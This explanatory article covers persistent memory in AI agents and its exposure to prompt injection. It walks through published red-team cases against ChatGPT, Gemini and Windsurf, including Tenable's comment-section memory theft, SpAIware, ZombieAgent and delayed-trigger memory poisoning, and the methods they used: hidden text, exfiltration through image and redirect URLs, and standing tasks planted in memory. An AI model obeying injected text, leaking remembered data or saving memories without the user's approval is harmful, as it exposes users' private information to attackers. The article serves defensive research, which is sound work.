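# Turning off persistent memory in AI agents to protect sensitive data from prompt injection

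## How agent memory and prompt injection work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. Many agents also have persistent memory, which means the software around the model saves information about the user or earlier work and supplies it to later tasks. Users don't have to explain themselves every time, but memory also collects private facts that the agent can access while it reads web pages and messages written by strangers. Some strangers write text meant to steer the agent, which is called prompt injection. One way to reduce the risk is to turn memory off, as OpenAI did in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and acts for the user.

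### Why a model starts each session blank

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text it takes in is its context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and anything its tools have fetched. To open a web page, for example, the model writes a command, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the page's text to the context. A session is one conversation or task, from start to end.

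Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and conversations don't change them. (A company may later train a new model on old chats, but that is a separate and much slower process.) Everything particular to one user's session is therefore in the context, and the next session begins without it. According to *Using agent memory*, documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a session by default starts with a fresh context, and whatever state the agent built up is gone when the session ends. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Osmani borrows Anthropic's comparison to a project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing of the previous shift. Leaving one session open forever doesn't avoid this, because even a context of a million tokens fills up, Osmani notes, and the model's performance degrades well before that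 point.

Memory in these products is storage outside the model. Software saves some text there and later puts part of it into a new context, where the model reads it along with everything else.

### Forms of memory in products

ChatGPT's memory has taken three forms in about two years. OpenAI announced the first, a list of saved facts, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* on 13 February 2024, as a test with a small share of users. OpenAI now dates the launch itself to April 2024. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, for example that they owned a coffee shop or liked meeting notes with action items at the bottom. They could also open the list and delete entries, but deleting a chat did not delete the facts saved from it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) acknowledges that this version wrote memories only during a conversation, that it relied on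 strong cues such as an explicit request to remember, and that its entries went stale.

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to draw on all of a user's earlier conversations as well as the list of saved memories. This relied partly on a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which reviews many conversations and automatically identifies what to carry forward.

The third form relies much more heavily on that background process. OpenAI began rolling out this form on 4 June 2026, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out Smarter ChatGPT Memory With Dreaming*. The process keeps rewriting what ChatGPT holds about a user, so that an upcoming trip to Singapore in July later becomes a past one, and it produces a readable summary that the user can correct. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that free accounts, which had not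 had dreaming before, would also get it. The old list is still available as an option.

These changes widened both what memory draws on and who decides what goes in. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists the possible sources as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files the user has stored, and content from connected apps (outside accounts that ChatGPT may read or act in) such as Gmail. Because anyone can send an email, connected apps can bring in text written by people other than the user. The summary is a high-level view, and ChatGPT may use details that it omits, so reading it doesn't show a user the whole memory, as reading the full list did in 2024.

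Agents that work on long tasks often have a fourth form of memory, note files that they keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a directory in which it can create, edit and delete files. The model checks the directory before it starts a task, records its progress, and opens particular files when it needs them. For a software project, the notes might be a progress log and a checklist of features. Notes like these are about the work rather than a person, but nothing in the format keeps personal details out. Anthropic says Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information to these files, and advises developers who want a stronger guarantee to strip such data themselves.

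### Writing to memory and reading from it

A simple model covers all four forms. It comes from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft built to measure attacks on agent memory. Let $M_t$ be the contents of memory after session $t$, with $M_0$ empty. When a session ends, the system performs a memory write:

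$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the record of the session: the user's request, each action the agent took, whatever came back from each action, and the final answer. $U$ stands for whatever the product does with that record, which might be extracting facts, merging them with older ones or rewriting a summary. Before a session starts, the system performs a memory read:

$$c_t = R(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

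where $x_t$ is the user's request and $c_t$ is the stored text that the system selects for it. (The paper's own symbol for $R$ is $\rho$.) The system joins $c_t$ to the request, and only then does the model begin to work. $R$ can be quite crude. A common method converts every stored item, and the request, into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then returns the few items nearest to the request.

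Suppose a woman asks her agent to explain a blood test, mentions that she has coeliac disease, and tells it to remember this. The request matters because OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to. Memory is still empty, so $c_1$ is empty too. After the session, $U$ condenses the record $\tau_1$ to one line, and $M_1$ now contains the fact that the user has coeliac disease.

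A week later she writes, "Book a table for four on Friday" ($x_2$). The request doesn't mention her health, but $R$ retrieves the stored line because it is relevant to a meal, so $c_2$ contains it. The agent searches for restaurants with gluten-free menus, opens several of their websites, picks one and fills in the booking form with a note for the kitchen. OpenAI gives a nearly identical example of the benefits of memory, in which ChatGPT can use a remembered dietary preference to refine a restaurant search. $U$ then runs again, on $\tau_2$, and may add the restaurant's name.

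Nothing has gone wrong here, but the second session put her medical condition in the same context as several web pages written by strangers. The record $\tau_2$ includes what the tools returned, so the text of those pages was also an input to the write step.

Real products are less orderly than the equations. ChatGPT wrote its early saved memories mid-conversation, and an agent with note files can read and write at any point, so both steps may happen several times in a session. Reading and writing are still separate operations, and a product can disable one without the other. For instance, a temporary chat in ChatGPT never writes to memory but can read existing memories if the user allows it. With memory fully off, $c_t$ is always empty and $M_t$ never changes.

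### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model treats as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation, while in an indirect one, the attacker plants it in a page, file or message for an agent to read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced indirect injection, demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat and other systems, and listed data theft among its consequences. Indirect injection is the main concern for a personal agent with a memory, since the user usually owns the data and has no reason to steal it.

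Such text can appear in emails and their attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, or any other web page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example. The company had trained a model to find attacks on the agent in Atlas, its web browser, and one of the attacks it found began with an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its text as an instruction, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

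A programmer can stop a database from running data as a command by sending the two separately, in what is called a parameterised query. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, which is why a model can't just ignore orders that come from an email. Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a continuation from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation marks one part as a command and another as data.

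Developers try to add such a mark by wrapping each stretch of text in a label giving its role, such as system, user or tool output, and training models to give the roles different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then showed the model a conversation in which every line carried the user label, and found that the style of the text overrode the label. The classifier gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being its reasoning, compared with 2% for user text.

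Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Training still helps against ordinary injections, which failed at least 98% of the time against all but one of the models in a related test by the same researchers. Versions designed to exploit the confusion succeeded in 56 to 70% of trials. Ye and colleagues read this gap as a sign that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track where text comes from. If they're right, new kinds of attack will tend to succeed.

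Neither David C nor OpenAI expects a complete fix. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly look like social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use on people. Such an attack may contain no suspicious phrase for a filter to catch.

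### Three conditions for data theft

If some injections will always succeed, it makes sense to ask what a successful one can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally, and so to send the data out

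The last step, exfiltration, is sending private data to someone who should not have it, and any route by which data can leave is an outbound channel. These channels are hard to count. Email is an obvious one, but an agent can also leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or offering the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the stolen text. An agent that lacks any one of the three capabilities can't be used for this kind of theft, even if it follows the injected instructions. Willison has little trust in products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He reports that vendors have usually fixed exfiltration flaws by closing the outbound channel.

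The restaurant booking met all three conditions. The agent had a medical fact in its context, it was reading strangers' web pages, and it could submit a form. The user had connected no email account and uploaded no files, so the private data came from memory alone.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposes adding persistent memory to Willison's list as a fourth item, because an attack can now arrive on one day and take effect on another. The company sells security products, so some alarm is to be expected, but the point about delay is sound. Memory doesn't quite belong on the list, though, because Willison's three items are conditions that a theft needs, and plenty of thefts need no memory. Memory instead extends the first two conditions by adding private data and by letting untrusted content from one session turn up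 in another.

Yang and colleagues found that all five memory systems they tested were susceptible to the second effect. Their example is an email containing a false claim that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory that believes the claim may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store it as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of its context.

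An injection can attack memory in two ways. It can extract data by making the agent reveal what the read step has loaded into $c_t$, which can happen within a single session. It can also insert instructions by getting the write step to save attacker text from the record $\tau_t$ into $M_t$. The harm may then come weeks later, when an unrelated request causes the read step to load that text as something the agent remembers about its user.

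## How an injected instruction extracts remembered data

The security company Tenable carried out a theft of this kind against ChatGPT and published every stage of it. Its advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (TRA-2025-11), whose timeline ends in March 2025, describes how a comment under a blog post could make ChatGPT reveal what it remembered about a reader. Tenable's longer report, *HackedGPT*, published on 5 November 2025, combined this flaw with several others into complete attacks. The researchers planted the text on blogs they had set up themselves.

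### A browsing model with no access to memory

ChatGPT already had a defence against this, and Tenable discovered how it worked largely through experiments. At the start of each conversation, ChatGPT added the user's saved memories to its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. To open a web page, it used a second model, SearchGPT, which read the page and sent back an answer. SearchGPT had no access to the memories or the user's conversation. In one test, the saved memories included the user's request for emojis in every answer, but SearchGPT's answers contained none.

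This design splits Willison's first two conditions between two models. SearchGPT reads text written by strangers, while ChatGPT, which holds the private data, doesn't read the page itself. Tenable found SearchGPT extremely easy to steer with injected text, but this should have mattered little because SearchGPT had no private data to leak.

### The theft from start to finish

In the first stage, before the user opens any page, ChatGPT loads the saved memories into the context, whatever the conversation is about. If memory had been off, the attacker could have taken nothing from earlier sessions. If ChatGPT had loaded only the memories relevant to the request, fewer would have been exposed.

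The user then asks for a summary of a blog post, and SearchGPT opens it. The attacker's text is in the comments, so the blog can be reputable and its author innocent, and a list of dangerous sites wouldn't have helped. Removing the comments before the model read the page would have stopped this attack, but not others. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack in which a search engine indexes a site built around an obscure topic, and SearchGPT reads the site when the victim simply asks about that topic.

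SearchGPT now treats the comment as an instruction. The attack would have ended here if the model had ignored the comment, but developers cannot count on that. The separation still protects the user's data, because SearchGPT has no information about the user.

SearchGPT obeys the comment and ends its summary with further instructions, this time meant for ChatGPT. The summary becomes part of the conversation, which ChatGPT reads in the same context as the memories. Tenable calls this conversation injection. OpenAI could have prevented it by limiting SearchGPT's reply to a few fixed fields, such as a date or a price, that leave no room for an instruction, but the user asked for a summary, which is free text.

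No data leaks until the user sends another message. ChatGPT then processes the whole conversation again to answer it and acts on the planted instruction. A user who noticed odd text at the end of the summary might have stopped there, but Tenable found a display bug that hid the text from the user while leaving it in the context. Closing the chat after reading the summary would have prevented this version of the attack.

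In the last stage, ChatGPT's answer includes images, which must be requested from web addresses to be displayed. ChatGPT checks these addresses first, but Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains that the check always approved Bing, whose search results redirect to other sites. Tenable couldn't alter the redirecting links, so it prepared one page for each letter of the alphabet, and the order of the requests spelled out the stolen text. Refusing to load outside images, or checking where each link finally led, would have prevented this leak.

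Sending one letter per request works rather well for extracting memory, because the write step has already condensed long conversations into short facts such as "coeliac disease", which has only fourteen letters. The method is slow, so it would be a poor way to copy someone's entire email archive.

### Why the separation failed

Keeping memory away from the browsing model, SearchGPT, made the theft harder, since the attacker needed a second injection, a way to hide it and a further message from the user. The memories were still exposed because ChatGPT took in SearchGPT's output as ordinary text, which could work as an instruction.

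Tenable notes that the planted text appeared in the conversation as part of an earlier ChatGPT answer. Even a model that always respected role labels, unlike those that Ye and colleagues tested, might have been misled, because the label marked the attacker's words as ChatGPT's. Splitting an agent into a reader and a planner therefore helps only if the software also tracks where the reader's output came from.

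Tenable also used the same route to write to memory. It got SearchGPT's output to make ChatGPT save an instruction to leak private information in every future answer. The theft could then continue in later conversations, even if the user deleted the original chat. Other researchers made thefts persist in similar ways in the SpAIware and ZombieAgent demonstrations.

### What OpenAI fixed and what stayed open

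Tenable reported the link-check flaw to OpenAI on 10 December 2024 and sent its full report on the memory flaw on 30 December. By 16 March 2025, Tenable had asked for an update on the second report six times, and its timeline lists no reply to those requests. Both advisories state that OpenAI had not yet deployed a solution.

The clearest fix is for a different entry point. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes a link that opened ChatGPT and submitted an attacker's prompt as soon as the victim clicked it. Tenable reported the problem on 15 April 2025. OpenAI said on 30 April that every user had the fix, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. On 11 July, OpenAI described further changes, including protection against automatic submission and an improved link check.

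In November, Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven flaws and techniques but that several still worked in ChatGPT 5. It showed the comment-section theft working in ChatGPT 5, including the detour through Bing that it had first reported eleven months earlier. It demonstrated the memory-writing attack only on the older ChatGPT 4o. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* and The Hacker News both relayed Tenable's finding that OpenAI had fixed some of the problems, but neither ran its own tests. OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory since then, so the 2025 demonstrations don't show whether this exact theft would work today.

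Google's Gemini had a related weakness that took fewer steps to exploit. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an injection that made Gemini request a web page whose address contained the user's saved information and location. Google had already restricted leaks through images and ordinary links, but those restrictions didn't cover requests from the browsing tool. Tenable reported the flaw on 16 April 2025, Google announced a fix on 18 June, and Tenable confirmed the next day that it could no longer reproduce it.

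Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) describes another attack, which didn't require Gemini to open a page. A hostile website added searches to a visitor's Google history. When Gemini later read that history to personalise its answers, it treated the planted searches as instructions and produced a link containing the visitor's saved information. Google withdrew the vulnerable model. A search history behaves like an agent's memory if the agent reads it and strangers can add to it, though it isn't usually thought of as one.

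### Why memory raises the stakes

Suppose a man asks his agent about a biopsy in March, a debt in April and a custody dispute in May. In June he asks it to find flights to Lisbon. If the agent has no memory, a successful injection on a travel site could expose his dates, his destination and anything else he typed for that task. If the agent loads a full list of memories, the same injection could also expose the biopsy, the debt and the dispute, even though the agent needed none of them to find a flight.

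*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) analyses this using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting where someone first shared it. A user who tells an assistant about an illness to understand a test result hasn't agreed to have the illness mentioned in an email to a colleague. A memory system that retrieves text by similarity of meaning has no record of that limit.

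Users often don't choose what goes into memory. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites earlier research in which users had not initiated 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries, and 28% of entries contained personal information. In June and July 2026, the researchers gave details of invented people to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, then questioned each product about them. The memory that users could inspect contained on average about 20% fewer personal attributes than the products had stored. All five products also revealed some information after the researchers had deleted everything. A user who reads the visible memory and finds it harmless may therefore be wrong about what an attacker could get.

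Models can leak remembered data even without an attacker. The CIMemories benchmark gives a model an invented person's profile as memory and asks it to do a task, such as applying for a loan. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that each detail is labeled for each task, so income is necessary for the loan and medical history is inappropriate. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that frontier models inappropriately revealed up to 69% of attributes on this benchmark. Leaks also accumulate with use. In *It Takes Two* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B had wrongly disclosed about 26% of attributes at least once after 48 tasks. Models that volunteer irrelevant details to a lender are unlikely to protect them well from an attacker trying to extract them.

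An agent's memory gives an attacker a convenient summary of a person. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, lists income, medical history, legal correspondence and intimate disclosures among the things an attacker could learn from it, and phishing, fraud and blackmail among the ways to use that information.

### Data in the context and data the agent must fetch

An agent with access to an email account doesn't start with the emails in its context, so an injection has to make it search the inbox and open a message to steal one. The surrounding software can log or refuse each of these actions, or ask the user to confirm it. Saved memories in ChatGPT were already in the context, so the attacker didn't need to make the model retrieve them. *PersistBench* (2026) describes placing long-term memories in the system prompt as the current practice for conversational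 assistants.

Once data is in the context, the model's refusal to reveal it is the only protection before the outbound channel. That protection can be strong, but it depends on how the attacker asks. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) used 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for injections, to try to make agents email out details they had seen while working. Requests for the user's password alone failed every time on all models but one. When the injection asked for the password together with one or two other details, such as an address or an account balance, the success rate rose significantly.

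Many agents with large memories fall between these two cases. They don't load everything, but the system retrieves items automatically, with no action that a user would see or approve. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, examined agents that retrieve again after every tool call, using the tool's latest response as the search key. Written out, the nearest-match retrieval described earlier is

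$$R(M, x) = \{\, d \in M : \mathrm{dist}(e_x, e_d) \text{ is among the } k \text{ smallest} \,\}$$

where $e_x$ and $e_d$ are the number lists for the search key $x$ and a stored record $d$, and $k$ is how many records the system loads. In an ordinary session the user writes $x$. Here the tool writes it, so whoever controls the tool can influence which memories come up.

### How much of a memory an attacker can extract

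Gao and colleagues built their attack around a malicious tool, such as a weather service that an agent's owner has added without knowing who runs it. The tool's responses bring memories into the context and lead the agent to include them in its next request to the tool, which carries the data out. These requests are hard to block outright because agents routinely send personal details to tools for legitimate reasons, such as booking a medical appointment.

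Earlier work had mostly studied a different attacker. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) considers one who queries an agent to recover other users' requests. Giving each user a separate memory prevents this, and Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 all do so. Separate memories don't stop a malicious tool, because it works inside the victim's own session.

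For the main experiments, the researchers filled an agent's memory with 200 records from conversations between patients and doctors. They varied how often the user's requests called the tool and counted how many different records reached it.

| How often the user called the malicious tool | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 80.0% | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| 20 times, with unrelated questions in between | 47.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
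| Once, followed by unrelated questions in the same session | 14.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Once, with an instruction then saved to long-term memory | 76.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% |

The best of the older methods, adapted to work through a tool, extracted 30.0% of the records from the GPT-5-mini agent in the 200-call setting. The attack in the last row is the most worrying because it used a single call to plant an instruction in memory, which 200 routine questions in later sessions kept triggering. Those questions were close in topic to the planted text, which helped the system retrieve it, but the attack still extracted 42.0% when the questions had little similarity to the text.

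With frequent calls, extraction also rose from about 60% when the agent loaded two records at a time to 90.5% when it loaded six. Using another model to filter the tool's responses cut the rate from 80.0% to 54.0%. Telling the agent in its standing instructions not to transmit private data cut it to 32.5%, which is still a serious loss when the data is someone's medical records.

Most of these results come from agents the researchers built themselves, with attack text they had optimised beforehand. In the frequent-call setting, the attack extracted 53.0% of the test records on Dify and 60.5% on Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents. Gao and colleagues didn't attack ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as consumer products, so their percentages don't measure the risk to ordinary users of those assistants. The nearest figure for such a product comes from what Jarin and colleagues present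 as a proof of concept, in which they gave Gemini the ability to send email and measured a 31.9% leakage rate of remembered details to outside recipients.

### Leaks in answers that never state the secret

The thefts described so far all move recognisable text, which a filter could in principle catch on its way out. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested whether private data in the context also affects answers that don't mention it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 invented memories and routine tasks, then trained a classifier to infer 15 kinds of fact, such as a health condition or a financial event, from the model's answers. The classifier detected about 64% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported about 32% of those that weren't. This is well above chance but too unreliable to establish anything about one person. A second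 model that only read the answers for disclosures detected 8%, with false alarms in 2.4% of cases.

An active attacker did far better, using prompt injection to recover all nine digits of a US Social Security number from a realistic personal agent in roughly 74% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model ever revealed the number when asked for it directly. The attack still needs an outbound channel, because the attacker must be able to read the agent's replies, but an ordinary message to a stranger can be enough. A filter that searched those messages for the number would have let them through.

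## How an injected instruction gets into memory and acts later

An attacker who extracts an agent's memory gets whatever it holds at that moment. An attacker can also add a false fact or an instruction to the memory, which is called memory poisoning. Text from one web page can then affect sessions that begin long after the user has closed the page.

### From a web page to a later session

Forcepoint, a security company, demonstrated the stages in 2026 with a travel assistant that could browse the web, as IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports. The attacker publishes a page that looks like an official notice about emergency bookings but contains text that people can't see. The assistant's browser tool downloads the page, and a separate program removes the formatting and passes all the readable text to the assistant, so the hidden text looks the same as the rest. The assistant then saves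 the attacker's claims about a travel company to long-term memory as useful facts.

The entry stays in memory, unused, until the user later asks for travel advice, by which time the page may no longer exist. The assistant then retrieves the entry and recommends the attacker's fake company.

In the notation introduced earlier, the hostile text first becomes part of $\tau_s$, the record of some session $s$. For it to matter in a later session $t$, three conditions must hold:

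$$m \in M_s, \qquad m \in M_{t-1}, \qquad m \in R(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $m$ is the version of the text that the write step saved. It has to get into memory, remain there through every rewrite until session $t$, and be among the items that the read step selects for the request $x_t$. The model must then act on it. ChatGPT's early saved memories always met the third condition because the software loaded the whole list into every conversation. A system that retrieves only items related to the request may never retrieve an entry about travel for someone who never travels.

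Once the read step loads the entry, the model reads it alongside the user's real preferences, so it no longer looks like text from a website. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls this mixing of untrusted and trusted data "trust laundering" and says the result is very hard to trace.

The delay also makes testing harder. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes University of Calgary research on 2,614 simulated attacks against agents with memory. Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Those that changed the agent's behaviour gradually, or stayed inactive until triggered, could get past tests that checked each step separately.

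### A memory tool that the model calls itself

ChatGPT's first memory feature relied on a tool that the model could call by producing the right command, much as it did to open a web page. In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, tested whether a stranger's text could make the model call this tool. His post *ChatGPT* describes attempts using a Google Doc from a connected account, an uploaded image and a web page.

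The document and the image both worked. ChatGPT saved every bullet point in the document as a separate memory. Rehberger could also add dozens of false memories at once, or delete all of the user's saved memories.

The web page attack failed at first because ChatGPT fetched the text but didn't call the memory tool. Rehberger wondered whether OpenAI had programmed the software to block tools once untrusted text entered the conversation. That would have been a strong defence, because no wording could get around it. After more tests, he concluded there was no such block. The resistance seemed to come from a language model judging the text, and he got past it a few times, though not reliably.

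ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice above its reply, and users could click it to see what had changed. A user who missed the notice would have had to check the list of memories to find the change.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that an outsider could alter data stored in a user's account and so affect all later conversations, which is a security problem by any usual definition. He also said he'd like to understand OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI may have seen only a model following bad instructions, which is a matter for training, rather than a security flaw for its engineers to fix.

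### SpAIware and what its fix left open

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report, in which the same kind of memory write led to continuous data theft. He called the attack SpAIware, and Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes its stages. Someone using the ChatGPT app for Mac opens a hostile website or document. The injected text makes ChatGPT save an instruction as a memory, and every new conversation loads that memory. As long as the memory remains, ChatGPT's answers include an invisible image, and the app's request for the image sends the conversation to the attacker's server.

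Rehberger had reported leaks through images in April 2023, and that December OpenAI introduced the link check that Tenable later got around. The check ran in the user's app, not on OpenAI's servers, and at first only the web version had it. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024 had the same gap. Memory made the gap more serious because a single visit to a web page could expose all the conversations that followed, rather than one conversation at a time. Rehberger noted that a stored instruction could in principle also fetch new instructions from the attacker's server, so the attacker wouldn't have to decide everything in advance.

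In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the Mac app so that data could no longer leave through images, but Rehberger stressed that a website or document could still make ChatGPT save any memory. The Hacker News (2024) reported that OpenAI had extended memory to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users at the start of that month, so the remaining flaw affected far more people.

Blocking the route used to send data out was a sensible priority because it stopped the theft. But it did not address false memories, which can mislead a user without any data leaving the system. It also left ChatGPT exposed if someone found another route, as Tenable did.

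The same combination turned up a year later in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* describes how a comment in a source file could make the agent save a memory without asking the developer, and how that memory could then cause later conversations to leak through images. A small indicator in the corner of the screen showed that something had happened, but Rehberger says he sometimes failed to notice a new memory right away during regular use. Users who aren't looking for new memories may be more likely to miss them.

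Rehberger reported the flaw to Windsurf on 30 May 2025. The company acknowledged it within days but didn't answer his further questions, so he published a partial account three months later. Windsurf then told him it would work on fixes but gave no date. He pointed out that two other coding agents, Devin and Manus, only suggested memories to the user, so Windsurf had chosen to save memories without approval.

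### A write that waits for the user's next message

Google had generally kept Gemini from calling sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it was processing untrusted text. ChatGPT lacked this defence for documents and images. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explained in February 2025 how Rehberger got around it by spreading the attack over two messages.

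In Rehberger's demonstration, a user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks Gemini for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end the summary with an instruction to write to memory if the user gives an ordinary reply. Gemini then offers to tell the user more. When the user accepts, Gemini treats the memory write as the user's request, so the defence doesn't apply. Gemini recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

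Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he first reported the underlying trick. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low but left open the possibility of a fix. Rehberger promised to update his post if Google fixed the problem, and the post lists no such update.

Google's rating is easier to defend on likelihood than on impact. The victim had to upload a hostile document, only paying subscribers had the feature at the time, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information. But people often accept an assistant's offer of more information, and a single reply could leave a false entry in memory indefinitely.

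According to Techzine, Google had responded to an earlier attack by restricting how Gemini displayed links. That left no known way to get data out, so Google took no further steps against the delayed trigger. OpenAI had made much the same decision about SpAIware.

### A shared file that plants a standing task

By September 2025, OpenAI had restricted the use of memory with connected apps, which it then called connectors. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it used a connected app. It also could not open web addresses that an attacker had placed in memory.

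The first rule stopped ChatGPT from using memory after a connected app. This seems sensible, because an agent that has just read strangers' emails shouldn't be able to save new memories. But Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, found that ChatGPT could still read memory first and use a connected app afterwards. Text in files that the user shared in a chat could also still make ChatGPT create, change or delete memories.

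The attack used both gaps. The user shares a file from the attacker with ChatGPT once, and hidden text in the file makes ChatGPT save two standing tasks to its memory. The first is to open a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sends a message, and follow the instructions in it. The second is to save any sensitive information the user mentions. From then on, ChatGPT reads its memory and carries out the attacker's task before answering the user.

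Splitting the attack between memory and an email seems to have bypassed OpenAI's second rule as well. The email contained the web addresses that carried the data out, while the memory contained only the task of reading that email. ChatGPT sent the data one character at a time through addresses prepared in advance, much as in Tenable's attack. Because of the second task, ChatGPT kept saving material worth stealing to memory, including facts the user had never asked it to keep.

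Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Controls on outgoing data would not have stopped this attack, because it didn't need to send anything out.

Babo reported the flaws on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days, and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates the public report to 8 January 2026.

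Some details of the barrier remain uncertain. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describes the first rule the same way, but it relies on Radware's report and so isn't independent confirmation. Radware doesn't explain what the December fix changed. *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, mentions new limits on opening links from emails. If that was the whole fix, OpenAI had again blocked a route for sending data out without changing how instructions get written to memory.

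### Writes that need no prompt injection

An attacker can sometimes change a model's memory without fooling the model. In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX announced a flaw it called "Tainted Memories", which let a hostile web page write directly to ChatGPT's memory. LayerX presented it as a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's new browser, although it affected ChatGPT users in any browser.

The method, cross-site request forgery, is much older than language models. When someone logs in to a website, the browser stores a small file called a cookie and sends it with each later request so the site can recognise the user. A hostile page can make the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the cookie, and the site treats the request as the user's own unless it has protection against this.

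In an attack LayerX describes, the user clicks a link, and the linked page sends a forged request that puts hidden instructions into ChatGPT's memory. No model reads the page, so training a model to resist injections would not help at this stage. The text first reaches the model when a later conversation loads it, which can happen on any of the user's devices because the memory belongs to the account. In the demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT for a program, and the program it wrote would have downloaded and run code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT sometimes gave a mild warning or blocked the attempt.

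LayerX considered Atlas users the most exposed because Atlas keeps them logged in to ChatGPT by default and stopped only 6 of the 103 malicious pages LayerX tried, or about 6%. Chrome stopped 47% and Edge 53%.

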